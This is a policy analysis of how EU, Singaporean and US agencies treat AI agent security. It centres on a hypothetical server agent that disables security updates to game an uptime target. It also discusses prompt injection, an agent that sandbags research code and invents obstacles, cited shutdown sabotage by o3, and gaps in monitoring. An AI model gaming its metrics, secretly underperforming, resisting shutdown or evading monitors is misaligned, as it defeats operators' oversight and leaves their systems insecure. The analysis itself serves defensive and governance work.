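ENISA does not appear to have published any guidance specifically on AI agents by early December 2026. Its closest text is a July note, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, on the immediate and medium-term cyber security challenges of the most advanced models. Nearly all the challenges ENISA (2026) described involve attackers who use AI. It cited industry research that attackers can exploit a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure, and it listed threats including autonomous attack campaigns, model poisoning and compromised software suppliers.

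ENISA addressed organisations' own AI agents in one recommendation, which was to secure the computers and browsers on which the agents operate because these are "critical new attack surfaces". ENISA treated agents as possible targets for attackers and did not discuss what they might do without an attacker's involvement.

That omission matters for ENISA's advice on updates. ENISA warned that committees which approve changes to IT systems may be too slow against automated attacks, so providers of critical services may have to let software install patches without waiting for approval. It recognised that an automatic update could break a system and cause downtime, which is a harm without an attacker, but it did not consider that an agent might avoid updates to prevent downtime. If a company gave such an agent control over patching and removed human approval to save time, it would also remove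 one of the best controls against the uptime shortcut. ENISA did ask for human oversight elsewhere in the note, mainly in responding to incidents and prioritising alerts.

ENISA also recommended using the AI Act to make sure that developers assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its footnote on Article 55 describes the AI Office's powers and gives large-scale cyber attacks as the example of a systemic risk, but does not mention loss of control. ENISA's officials may consider loss of control the AI Office's responsibility. That division of labour would be sensible if the Office also advised the companies that run agents.

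ENISA was still concentrating on attackers in the autumn. In November, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported the agency's view that AI was shrinking the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Outside experts had similar priorities. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argued that Europe has a "governance gap" on autonomous cyber operations and called for real-time monitoring, investment in AI defences and less dependence on American models.

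### Cyber security in the AI Act and the European standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The cyber security requirement covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, for example by poisoning its training data. The uptime shortcut involves no third party, so only the robustness requirement could cover it. Whether it does is uncertain, because an agent that efficiently pursues the wrong goal has no obvious fault.

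The standards body ETSI was less strict about this division. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) builds on the British code of practice. Because it is a European standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Unlike the AI Act's rules for advanced models, it applies directly to the company with the server agent. ETSI's "system operators" are organisations that deploy or maintain AI systems in their own infrastructure, and ETSI notes that they can be deployers under the AI Act.

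Like the British code, the standard is mainly about attacks. ETSI defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In the uptime case, a human defined the objective, and the problem is how the agent met it. The requirements don't mention agents or misaligned objectives.

The security controls that the ETSI standard shares with the code, such as restricted permissions and human oversight, would help anyway. The standard's advice on logs is less reliable. It recommends that operators analyse logs to check that models "continue to produce desired outputs" and to detect unexpected behaviour. If the operator treats uptime as the desired output, the agent will pass this check every month. An operator who looked for unexpected configuration changes would find the problem quickly.

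A provision on documentation may be more useful. ETSI recommends that developers record a system's limitations and potential failure modes and make the documentation available to operators. Suppose a developer tests its model under the EU's code of practice and finds that the model sometimes disables safeguards to meet a target. If the developer documented this, its customers could restrict their agents accordingly. This would connect the AI Office's work on models to ordinary security practice. However, the provision is only a recommendation, and the standard is voluntary.

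### The German and French agencies

National agencies have written more about agents than ENISA has, though they don't speak for the EU. The most useful text is *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* by ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, because it directly addresses failures without an attacker. It defines the cyber security of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities, and of ways to fix them, to guarantee confidentiality, integrity and availability "face à un attaquant" (against an attacker). ANSSI classes wrong results, hallucinations and poor performance as safety problems, which involve no malicious intent.

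ANSSI makes an exception for safety failures that could indirectly affect cyber security, and says it will deal with them only from that angle. In one of its examples, which is close to the uptime case, an AI system that writes firewall rules from requests in ordinary language produces rules that are too permissive, and an attacker uses the gap to get into the network. By the same reasoning, ANSSI would take an interest in an agent that turned off security updates, because an attacker could exploit that, but not in the agent that surveys only happy customers.

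The exception is a little broader than the definition suggests. In another of ANSSI's examples, which doesn't mention an attacker, a model misjudges how sensitive an organisation's documents are, so the wrong protection rules apply and confidentiality may suffer. But all of ANSSI's examples begin with a model that fails at its task, and an agent with excellent uptime would not look like a failure to the people monitoring it.

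In 2025, ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote a paper subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems" about systems built on language models. According to the summary in ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the agencies recommended limiting these systems' access rights, making their decision-making transparent and having humans supervise critical decisions. "Zero trust" is a security approach in which no user or component gets access simply because it is already inside the network. This approach would also restrain an agent that takes the uptime shortcut, though a company would still need to realise that turning off updates was a critical decision.

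BSI's other advice, including a guide to "evasion attacks" such as prompt injection, is more about attackers. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reported that BSI considers agents especially at risk and sees no "single bullet proof solution". The guide's countermeasures include anomaly monitoring, which could reveal an agent taking a shortcut as well as an attack. According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*, a BSI spokesperson later told a news agency that the office was working on security criteria and best practices for agents. The spokesperson also warned that criminals could exploit agents for cyber attacks.

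In France, guidance on agents came later than guidance on generative AI in general. Campus Cyber's *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026) helps organisations apply ANSSI's 2024 recommendations and expressly excludes agents. ANSSI then published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a guide to securing agentic AI, on 30 October 2026. It is part of a series of short summaries of good practice for security professionals.

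### What a company with a server agent has to do

A company that deploys an agent has no duties under Article 55, but it may have some under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cyber security. NIS2 applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. It requires them to manage risks using an "all-hazards" approach that covers system failures and human error as well as attacks. This is broader than ANSSI's definition. A hospital that gave an agent control over its servers would have to consider how the agent might fail, although the directive does not mention misaligned objectives.

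A 2024 regulation that implements NIS2 has more specific rules on patches for cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital businesses. They need procedures to make sure they apply security patches within a reasonable time. If a cloud provider's agent disabled updates, the lack of an attacker would not excuse the provider.

| Text | Does it apply to the company with the server agent? | What it offers against the uptime shortcut |
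|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | No, only to developers of the most advanced models | The developer assesses misalignment with human intent |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Indirectly, if the agent is a high-risk system | Resilience to faults, which may not include a misaligned objective |
| NIS2 | Yes, in the sectors it covers | A duty to manage all hazards, and patching rules for some digital businesses |
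| ETSI EN 304 223 | If the company chooses to follow it | Limited permissions, human oversight and analysis of logs |
| ANSSI's definition | As a guide to how ANSSI sees the subject | Covers the shortcut because an attacker could exploit it |

If the company found the disabled updates before anyone broke in, it would probably not have to report them. NIS2 calls this a "near miss", meaning an event that could have compromised a system but did not. Organisations can report near misses voluntarily to their national cyber security authorities, but it is the AI Office that could ask the developer to correct the model.

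The company may not receive information from the developer either. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to businesses that build AI systems with them. A company that builds its own server agent should receive this documentation, but if it buys a finished agent, the vendor receives it instead. Under the code of practice, developers publish summaries of their risk reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A company that wants to know how often a model disables safeguards to meet a target may therefore have to ask before signing a contract.

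## October 2025 to mid-2026: Singapore's cyber agency excludes AI safety but lists deceptive agents

Unlike ENISA, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published a guide to securing AI agents. In the final text, from June 2026, CSA states that the guide does not specifically address AI safety, but an annex lists misaligned and deceptive behaviour among the threats. Five months earlier, another Singaporean authority, IMDA, had advised companies on agents that go wrong without an attacker. A company with the server agent could therefore find useful advice in Singapore, but some of it is outside the CSA guide, the document its security team is most likely to read.

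### The draft and the final text

Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cyber security, announced the draft addendum at a conference in October 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA)'s *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025). The consultation ran from 22 October to 31 December. CSA announced the final version on 17 June 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). CSA's web page gives the same date but still has a line about releasing the text "for public consultation", so a visitor could easily mistake the final version for a draft.

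The text is an addendum to CSA's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. Its measures are voluntary, and CSA wrote them for "system owners", which would include the company whose agent turned off security updates.

CSA had already excluded AI safety from its 2024 guidelines, which cover cyber security risks to AI systems. Those guidelines also leave out fairness, transparency, and criminals' use of AI in cyber attacks and scams. CSA kept safety out of scope in the addendum on agents, but noted that some of the addendum's controls may help with it.

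How much this excludes depends on what "AI safety" means. If it means every failure without an attacker, as in the French agency's definitions, the uptime shortcut is out of scope. If it means harm to people, such as dangerous advice or unfair decisions, an agent that leaves a server unpatched could still be a security problem. The rest of the addendum fits the narrower meaning better, because CSA includes actions that follow from an agent's misunderstanding among "rogue actions". An agent can misunderstand an instruction without any attacker being involved. (Agencies do not use the word "rogue" consistently, and the joint guidance of May 2026 has a different sense of "rogue agents".)

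### How an agent comes to take a rogue action

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, gave a fuller explanation in a discussion paper in October 2025. They list rogue actions as one of three ways the security of agents differs from that of other AI. The other two are that agents have more components to attack and more ways to leak sensitive data.

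Causes of rogue actions include prompt injection and misalignment, which takes two forms in the paper. An agent may misunderstand what the user wants and pursue the wrong task, or imperfect training may leave it with goals that nobody wanted. One example in the paper is coding agents that try to cheat their way past tests instead of completing the task.

These causes match the three versions of the uptime case. Prompt injection covers the hidden text on the web page, and misunderstanding covers the agent that reads "don't let this server go down" too strictly. The coding agent that cheats on its tests behaves much like the server agent that turns off updates to improve its uptime figure. All three causes are in a chapter called "Security Threats to Agentic AI", so CSA has treated an uncompromised model with a misaligned objective as a security threat at least once.

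The paper is still mostly about attackers. Its summary says it will explain how attackers could exploit agents, and it names confidentiality, integrity and availability as the properties to protect. It gives an example vulnerability for each of six common agent designs, and every example involves hostile or untrusted input. In the longest example, a staff chatbot reads a poisoned page on the company wiki and emails the payroll file to an attacker.

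The advice on attacks is also more definite. CSA and FAR.AI want security policy to be based on the assumption that an agent which reads untrusted data may be hijacked, and to limit the damage it could then do. For misalignment, they recommend careful alignment during design and training, testing before deployment and oversight afterwards. The company with the server agent can test and oversee it, but probably bought the model from a developer and had no part in training it.

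CSA and FAR.AI recognise this difficulty in general terms. They describe a typical arrangement in which one company builds the model, another provides the tools for making agents and a third uses the agent. The builder has to keep the model free from problems such as data poisoning, and the user is responsible for what the agent reads and which permissions it has. The tendency to take the uptime shortcut comes from the model, but the user gives the agent the power to change update settings, so the builder and the user could each reasonably expect the other to prevent it.

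One practice in the paper would particularly help the user. In a survey of government agencies and businesses, supplemented by existing industry surveys, CSA and FAR.AI found that many agents start with read-only permission and gain narrow permissions to make changes once they have proved reliable. During the first stage, the server agent could only recommend turning off updates, and an administrator who read the recommendation would see the problem before it did any harm. But if the company judged reliability by forecasts of uptime, it might give the agent new permissions because of its proposal to turn off updates, which should have disqualified it.

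### The OWASP entry on misaligned agents

Annex A of the addendum reproduces a list of threats from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists of software weaknesses are standard references for security teams. One entry, "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors", covers agents that carry out harmful or forbidden actions, and may give deceptive responses, to meet their objectives. OWASP's examples include a trading system that makes illegal trades to reach a profit target and reports that it has followed the rules.

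The server agent fits the first half of this description. Company rules required patches to be installed promptly, and the agent broke them to meet its objective. It did not necessarily deceive anyone, since its uptime figure was accurate. It would be deceptive if an administrator asked whether the server was up to date and it said yes.

This difference affects which of OWASP's mitigations would work. Some are ordinary security controls that would help against the shortcut, such as enforcing policy restrictions, logging the agent's actions and asking a person to confirm high-risk ones. Others aim to detect deception, for example by checking whether an agent behaves consistently or by having a red team look for mismatches between its reasoning and its output. These could miss an agent that takes the same shortcut every time and doesn't hide it.

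The deception checks are still good evidence of what the annex covers, since a company has little reason to test whether a model is misleading its operator unless it thinks the model might do so. This evidence is weaker because CSA reproduced the entry from another organisation's list, and may have wanted to include the complete list without deciding that every item was within its own responsibilities.

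### The uptime agent under CSA's method

The body of the addendum sets out a method for finding risks, which matters more than the annex because it determines what a security team will look for. CSA drew on a framework by GovTech, the government's technology agency, that starts with what an agent can do. *Request for Comment Response* (2025), by the cyber security company CrowdStrike, describes the framework's groups as cognitive, interaction and operational capabilities. Roughly, these cover how an agent reasons and plans, how it communicates with people and other systems, and what it can run or change. The server agent's ability to change settings is an operational capability.

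This is a promising start for the uptime case, because an agent that can change update settings can misuse that ability for any reason. The next steps are narrower. The owner maps the agent's workflow, for example to find openings for threat actors, and can also use taint tracing, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the system to see whether it can influence a sensitive action.

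Taint tracing works well in the attack version. The agent reads an untrusted web page and can then change the update settings, so the owner can see the dangerous path and block it. In the shortcut version, the agent reads only the company's own logs, which are accurate and free of tampering, so there is no tainted data to trace. If the owner also treated the model's own plans as untrusted, the same trace would flag the path from the model to the update settings in both versions. That would be a sensible precaution, but an owner thinking only of attackers might well not take it.

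| Step or control | Hidden text on a web page | The agent's own shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| List the agent's capabilities | Shows that it can change update settings | Shows the same |
| Look for openings for threat actors | Finds the web page | Finds nothing |
| Trace tainted data | Shows a path from the page to the settings | Shows nothing unless the owner distrusts the model's plans |
| Limit the agent's permissions | Prevents the change if the agent doesn't need this access | Prevents it on the same condition |
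| Require approval for high-impact actions | Works if changing update settings counts as high-impact | Works on the same condition |
| Monitor the agent's calls | May reveal a sudden change in behaviour | May miss a habit the agent has had from the first day |

So the controls work about equally well in both versions, while the methods for finding risks work much better for the attack. Owners choose controls to deal with the risks they have found, so a company whose server agent never reads outside material could follow these methods, conclude that the agent was low-risk and leave its permissions unchanged.

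CSA illustrates its method with agents that write software, take on new clients and detect fraud. The first is closest to the uptime case, because the agents that cheat on tests in the discussion paper also write code. An owner could use the same method to analyse such cheating by asking at each step what the agent might do to get a good score, as well as what an attacker might do.

### What the consultation responses asked for

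CrowdStrike and the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, both commented on the draft. Neither published response objected to leaving AI safety out or asked CSA to say more about misaligned objectives.

CrowdStrike asked CSA to widen the scope in another direction, by connecting the security of AI with the use of AI for security and by adding adversaries' use of agents to the threats that organisations plan for. It also recommended the kinds of products it sells, such as tools that monitor AI behaviour, so its commercial interests may have influenced its priorities.

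Even so, some of CrowdStrike's proposals would help against the uptime shortcut. The draft already recommended sending an agent's calls through a central gateway and passing the logs to the security team, who could cut off the agent's access if they saw an anomaly. CrowdStrike wanted organisations to treat these logs as security data, and to record which tools an agent used, how much autonomy it had and what approvals it had received. In the uptime case, the log would show that the agent had disabled updates without approval. The security team could then turn the updates back on, even though the log would not show why the agent had disabled them.

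CrowdStrike also asked for a checklist of what to expect from vendors of agents that run as online services. The draft acknowledged that taint tracing may be impractical for customers of these services, and suggested that they question the vendor, use red teams and have someone formally accept the remaining risk. A customer could ask the vendor how often the agent disables safeguards to meet a target, but the draft does not suggest that question.

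The draft's goal was "adequate" human oversight. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), AmChamSG asked what would be adequate for irreversible decisions and how people could supervise agents that act so quickly. It also proposed regular penetration tests, especially after a new version of an application.

The uptime case shows why irreversibility is a poor guide to which actions need approval. If a company required approval only for irreversible actions, the agent could turn off updates without it, because an administrator can turn them back on in seconds. Without the updates, though, an attacker could break in and do permanent damage. A better rule would also require approval for any change that weakens a safeguard, even one that is easy to reverse.

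AmChamSG also wanted CSA to refer to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The chamber's stated reason was consistent documentation and reporting, but the reference might also have led some owners to consider misalignment, because the standard covers AI risks more broadly than security guidance does.

The two organisations' responses suggest that CSA was under little pressure from these parts of industry to cover misaligned agents. Their silence on AI safety is weak evidence of their views on it, because they were commenting on a security document and may have thought the exclusion too obvious to mention.

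### IMDA's framework for companies that use agents

IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, while CSA was still working on the final addendum. The framework is voluntary too, but it has a wider subject, which is how organisations can use agents responsibly. IMDA groups the possible harms by outcome:

- erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date
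- unauthorised actions, which are outside what the agent is allowed to do
- biased or unfair actions
- data breaches
- disruption to connected systems

Most of these can happen with or without an attacker. The uptime shortcut is an unauthorised action, since IMDA's examples include an agent that fails to seek human approval when company policy requires it. A company can treat the result as a problem without first deciding whether the agent was hijacked, misread an instruction or gamed its goal. This helps because the three cases can look identical on the server.

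IMDA's framework less clearly covers the agent that surveys only happy customers, which ANSSI's definition would exclude. A company might call the survey an erroneous action, although the agent made no mistake by its own metric. An outcome-based approach works best when someone has written down the rule the agent breaks.

IMDA asks organisations to assess the risks before they use an agent and to limit its autonomy and access accordingly. They should make specific people accountable for the agent and decide which of its actions need human approval. IMDA also asks for technical controls, including testing the agent before use, introducing it gradually and monitoring it. People who work with agents should get the information and training to use them responsibly.

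The framework's advice on testing goes furthest beyond a search for attackers. IMDA recommends checking whether an agent completes its task, uses its tools correctly and complies with policy, and repeating the tests because an agent's behaviour varies. To test the server agent this way, a company could set up a copy of its servers on which most downtime comes from reboots after updates. It would give the agent its usual uptime target and the patching policy, include no hostile text, run the agent many times and count how often it changes the update settings.

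A company could also follow the framework and miss the problem. If it tested policy compliance only on easy tasks, where patching didn't reduce uptime, breaking the rules would not improve the agent's results. The tester has to set tasks where the metric conflicts with the policy, and someone who had read about specification gaming would be much more likely to think of this.

### Is the exclusion a gap?

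Singapore's law does not fully explain why CSA left AI safety out. The Cybersecurity Act 2018 defines cyber security as a state in which a computer is protected from unauthorised access or attack and, because of this, stays available and keeps its integrity and confidentiality. This definition emphasises attackers more than the American definition of information security. But an agent that turns off updates makes a server less protected from attack, so CSA could address that shortcut within the Act's definition. The agent that surveys only happy customers would be much harder to include.

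The Act's definition of an incident is less clear. It covers an act or activity that someone carries out through a computer "without lawful authority" and that harms cyber security. The server agent's account had permission to change the settings, but company rules prohibited this particular change, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the agent had authority.

IMDA, the digital and media regulator, published its first general framework for AI governance in 2019, so guidance on unintended outcomes naturally extended its earlier work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a research body at Nanyang Technological University, cannot regulate companies. Its British and American counterparts have dropped "safety" from their names.

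The exclusion seems to be mainly a division of labour between CSA and IMDA. Teo is also minister for digital development and information, so she is responsible for both bodies, and they published guidance for the same organisations within months of each other. In Singapore, the company with the server agent can use CSA's addendum for attacks and IMDA's framework for most other failures. In the EU, the AI Office's rules on loss of control apply to only a handful of developers, so the company has to find guidance elsewhere.

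This division works only if a company reads both documents. In a large organisation, the security team may work from the addendum while a legal or compliance team works from the framework. The compliance team would then know that policy violations matter but might have no access to the servers, while the security staff who do have access might be looking only for attackers. CSA could reduce this risk by adding a sentence to its workflow method that tells owners to look for harmful actions the agent might take on its own.

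Neither text gives companies a ready-made test for specification gaming. The AI Safety Institute would be a sensible choice to develop one, since it specialises in testing. In 2025 it took part in an international exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security risks. A similar exercise could measure how often agents disable a safeguard when doing so improves their score, and CSA and IMDA could then refer companies to the results.

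## January to May 2026: the US asks about models that no one has compromised

On 8 January 2026, eight days after Singapore's consultation closed, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents and gave them until 9 March to respond. In its request for information, NIST treated misaligned objectives as a possible security risk even when nobody has attacked the model. Many respondents still wrote about attackers, and those who discussed uncompromised models disagreed about what the danger was.

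### What NIST asked, and where

CAISI, which ran the request for NIST, left out ordinary software flaws, such as mistakes in how a program manages memory. It wanted to hear about risks that come from putting a machine-learning model inside an agent, and NIST listed three:

- adversarial attacks, either in training (poisoned data) or in use (such as indirect prompt injection)
- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model
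- uncompromised models whose behaviour "may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity"

NIST gave specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives as examples of how an uncompromised model could do this.

The list is in the notice's background section. The summary at the top warns only of "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", all of which require an attacker. The numbered questions don't mention uncompromised models either. Most are broad enough to include them, since they cover "threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" in general, but their only example of a model-level control is robustness to prompt injection. Question 4(b) comes closest, because part of it is about how well people can undo an agent's "unwanted actions or trajectories", which can occur without an attacker.

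The summary left out the only risk that doesn't involve an attacker. An engineer who worked from it and the nine questions that NIST marked as priorities could therefore have written a full response without noticing that CAISI was interested in misalignment. But four days later CAISI raised the subject again, in plainer words, in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which refers to models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

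NIST's request excluded chatbots, general advice on the security of generative AI, and the use of agents to carry out cyber attacks. Unlike Singapore's cyber agency, NIST didn't exclude AI safety. The legal authority it cited covers research into the safety of AI systems as well as their robustness to attack.

CAISI has also found specification gaming in its own agent evaluations. It used a language model to search the evaluation logs and found several cases of cheating, which staff then checked by hand. Some involved "grader gaming", in which an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without properly doing the task. The server agent does much the same when it improves its uptime figure by turning off security updates.

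### A test based on effects

NIST's wording on uncompromised models amounts to a test of whether the model is free of tampering and whether its behaviour may threaten one of the three protected properties. NIST lists specification gaming and misaligned objectives only as examples, so an investigator doesn't have to prove either. In the uptime case, the investigator doesn't have to decide whether the operator's instruction was ambiguous or the agent took a shortcut, or answer the harder question of whether a model really has objectives.

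The server agent passes both parts. It had read only the company's own accurate logs, and nobody had poisoned or backdoored its model. Its unauthorised change to the server's configuration affects integrity immediately. An intruder might later use an unpatched flaw to copy the customer database or encrypt it for ransom. Security teams already treat a missing patch as a risk before anyone exploits it, so this later damage is relevant even though the intruder, not the agent, would do it.

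But the answer depends on the server. Suppose the agent turns off updates on a test machine that holds no real data, has no network connection and is due for wiping on Friday. The agent has gamed its goal in the same way, but it threatens almost nothing. This makes the threat hard for a developer to judge before release, because it can measure how often a model disables safeguards but can't know which machines customers will let the model control. A customer knows which machines its own agents control, so it can concentrate on the agents that can reach important systems.

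### An agent that quietly does worse work

This test is much harder to apply to an agent that secretly holds back. Suppose a company asks an agent that nobody has attacked to write code for several research projects. On some of them, the agent drops working solutions, reports obstacles that don't exist and hands in weaker code than it could have written.

The agent might do this because its training has made it reluctant to help with certain kinds of research. The main problem is that the agent hides its reluctance, because if it refused openly, the company could change the task or give it to somebody else.

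It is hard to say which protected property this threatens. There is no leak and no outage, so integrity is the best candidate. If integrity means only that nobody improperly changes or destroys information, writing poor code doesn't violate it. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the response from the AI search company Perplexity, uses a wider definition. It counts both "the completion of tasks in a substandard or manipulated manner" and misleading information as possible integrity violations. The agent's behaviour fits this definition because an invented obstacle is misleading information.

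The wider definition could cover far too much. If all substandard work violates integrity, so does a badly written summary, and the security team is responsible for the quality of everything the company's agents produce. Li and colleagues added that such work is "potentially due to malicious influence", but there is no such influence in this example. It might be better to count poor work only when the agent misreports it. The security team would then deal with an invented obstacle but leave an honest failure to whoever manages the work.

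An indirect argument also leads to the same answer. If the research was meant to produce a monitor that detects intruders, a worse monitor would leave some system less protected, much as a missing patch does. But by this reasoning, an agent that secretly underperforms at writing advertisements is not a security problem, though most managers would still want to know about the concealment.

Ordinary logs would do little to show that an agent was holding back, because a few more failures look normal if the agent often fails at hard tasks even when it tries. The company could instead give the agent pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If the agent consistently did worse on tasks with one purpose than on those with another, that would suggest it was holding back.

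### Can an authorised agent cause an incident?

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, counts more than 80 substantive responses to the request and describes indirect prompt injection as the consensus top threat. None of its ten main takeaways is about misalignment as such, but it notes that Anthropic and Microsoft both think the official definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

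Anthropic (2026) opened its response with this problem, arguing that NIST's guidance assumes harm comes from an outside attacker or a person who deliberately misuses the system. In NIST's guide to incident response, for example, all seven sample incidents begin with "an attacker". Anthropic wrote that "the central case" for agents is a system that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm.

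Anthropic also found that NIST had once come closer to covering this. The April 2024 draft of its risk profile for generative AI named mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but the final version in July dropped that language. The change of mandate in 2025 can't explain the removal, because the American institute didn't lose "safety" from its name until almost a year later. In January 2026 NIST in effect brought the subject back, under a mandate that emphasised security.

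Anthropic gave three examples of harm by an authorised agent. One agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails. Another has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third is barred from the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Anthropic argued that none of these meets US law's definition of an incident. The agents arguably have lawful authority, because the user granted the access they use, and the harm often has little to do with the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

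This goes too far for the deleted emails, since the destruction of information that the user wanted to keep is a plain loss of integrity. Anthropic also passed over the second half of the legal definition, which counts a violation of security or acceptable use policies as an incident. The two tests give different results:

| What the agent does | Does it threaten a protected property? | Does it break a policy? |
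|---|---|---|
| Deletes too many emails | Yes, integrity | Only if a rule required the company to keep them |
| Sends a message through a calendar invitation | Only if the message reveals or damages something | Yes, if the rules bar it from sending messages |
| Works out salaries from permitted files | Arguably, because it reveals something the company meant to keep secret | Yes, if the rule covers the information as well as the personnel system |
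| Turns off security updates | Yes, integrity first | Yes, company rules required prompt patching |
| Surveys only happy customers | No | Only if a rule says whom to survey |

The policy test fills some of the gaps, but only where someone has already written the right rule. Anthropic's argument is strongest for the salary case, because few companies would think to forbid an agent from combining documents it is allowed to read.

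Anthropic accepted that no definition can settle every case, since the answer often depends on what the user wanted and what happened next. It asked NIST to develop a shared vocabulary for these failures rather than a strict test. A shared vocabulary is a sensible first step, though it also suits a company that sells agents because it imposes no obligations.

As one safeguard, Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask when they are unsure what the user wants. In the hardest tasks, 16.4% of Claude's turns include such a question, more than double the share in the simplest tasks. Asking would probably resolve an ambiguous order such as "don't let this server go down". It would do less to prevent the shortcut, because an agent that is confident about its uptime target has no reason to ask. Anthropic therefore recommended combining several kinds of control, including isolated environments that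 limit the damage whatever the model tries to do.

### An insider or an unreliable worker?

*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, describes a misaligned agent with legitimate access as a "synthetic insider threat". Defences at the edge of the network don't react to the agent because its access is authorised. It can collect data and credentials in small, permitted steps, and it has no colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. An agent that can find its way around a large organisation may also be able to work out what the organisation monitors.

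Security staff already plan for employees who abuse their access, so this comparison gives them a familiar way to think about misalignment. Mallah argued that standard tests would miss a misaligned agent because they check for discrete attacks such as prompt injection. He wanted testers to watch agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions, looking for any that gather more access than they need, control what their overseers see, or deliberately underperform when they suspect a test.

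Mallah cited tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. These tests are good evidence that an uncompromised model can resist control. They don't show that an agent has secretly built up access inside a real company, and Mallah wrote that agents could evade monitoring "in principle". He also noted that models have deliberately underperformed in tests of their abilities. This supports his case for covert observation, because a test result means little if the model behaves differently once it recognises the test.

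The insider comparison fits the server agent less well. That agent doesn't gather credentials or hide anything, and it turns off updates under its own account. A company that looked only for spy-like behaviour could miss it.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raised the same concern as Mallah but gave more attention to training. It warned that alignment failures "can produce compromised agents absent any outside influence". NIST would call the same agents uncompromised, so NIST and the paper could describe the same facts in opposite terms, which is a good argument for the shared vocabulary that Anthropic asked for.

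Hayum and colleagues recommended that American standards for agents encourage developers to set out clear principles for a model's behaviour, train it for good reasoning as well as good results, and check for misalignment throughout training. One reason was research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive in general. They also cited OpenAI's finding that penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning. Only developers can follow most of these recommendations. A company that bought its server agent can't retrain the model, so it has to rely on monitoring and restricted permissions, which Hayum and colleagues also recommended.

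Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) addresses the same passage in NIST's request but raises a different danger. It predicts that most respondents will concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and argues that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because an agent that behaves differently each time can do harm too. Its example is an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two.

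The group had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often gave different results on the same task under the same conditions, and harmless rewording could change what they did. Between early 2024 and late 2025 the models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable, and larger models were sometimes less consistent.

This is solid evidence that agents can be dangerous without a hidden goal. But a consistent agent can still have a misaligned objective. A server agent that turned off updates on every run would get a perfect score for consistency. Princeton University also proposed a measure of compliance, which counts how often an agent breaks stated constraints. This would catch the server agent if the constraints included installing updates promptly. Mallah's long observation would find no scheme behind the inconsistent refunds.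 A company with important agents needs both approaches because they find different faults.

Rare shortcuts are hard to detect with either approach. The Princeton group ran each task five times. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut on one run in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. An agent that runs once a day on each of a thousand servers would take the same shortcut about 50 times a day, so a failure that testers are likely to miss could still be common in use.

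Unreliable agents don't automatically meet NIST's test either. An agent that deletes a production database by mistake clearly threatens integrity and availability. The Princeton University researchers argued that the inconsistent refunds are also a security vulnerability because the agent enforces policy unevenly. That argument is weak if the only result is that some customers get money and others don't.

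### Responses that went back to the attacker

Some respondents used language that could have covered misalignment but explained the problem as an attack. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI companies, listed "rogue action" first among its four main concerns. It defined this as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, which would include the uptime shortcut. The only cause it gave under that heading was prompt injection, which it called a core driver. Elsewhere the Forum mentioned emergent behaviour that nobody programmed and asked for research on reliability as well as prompt injection, but it did not discuss misaligned objectives.

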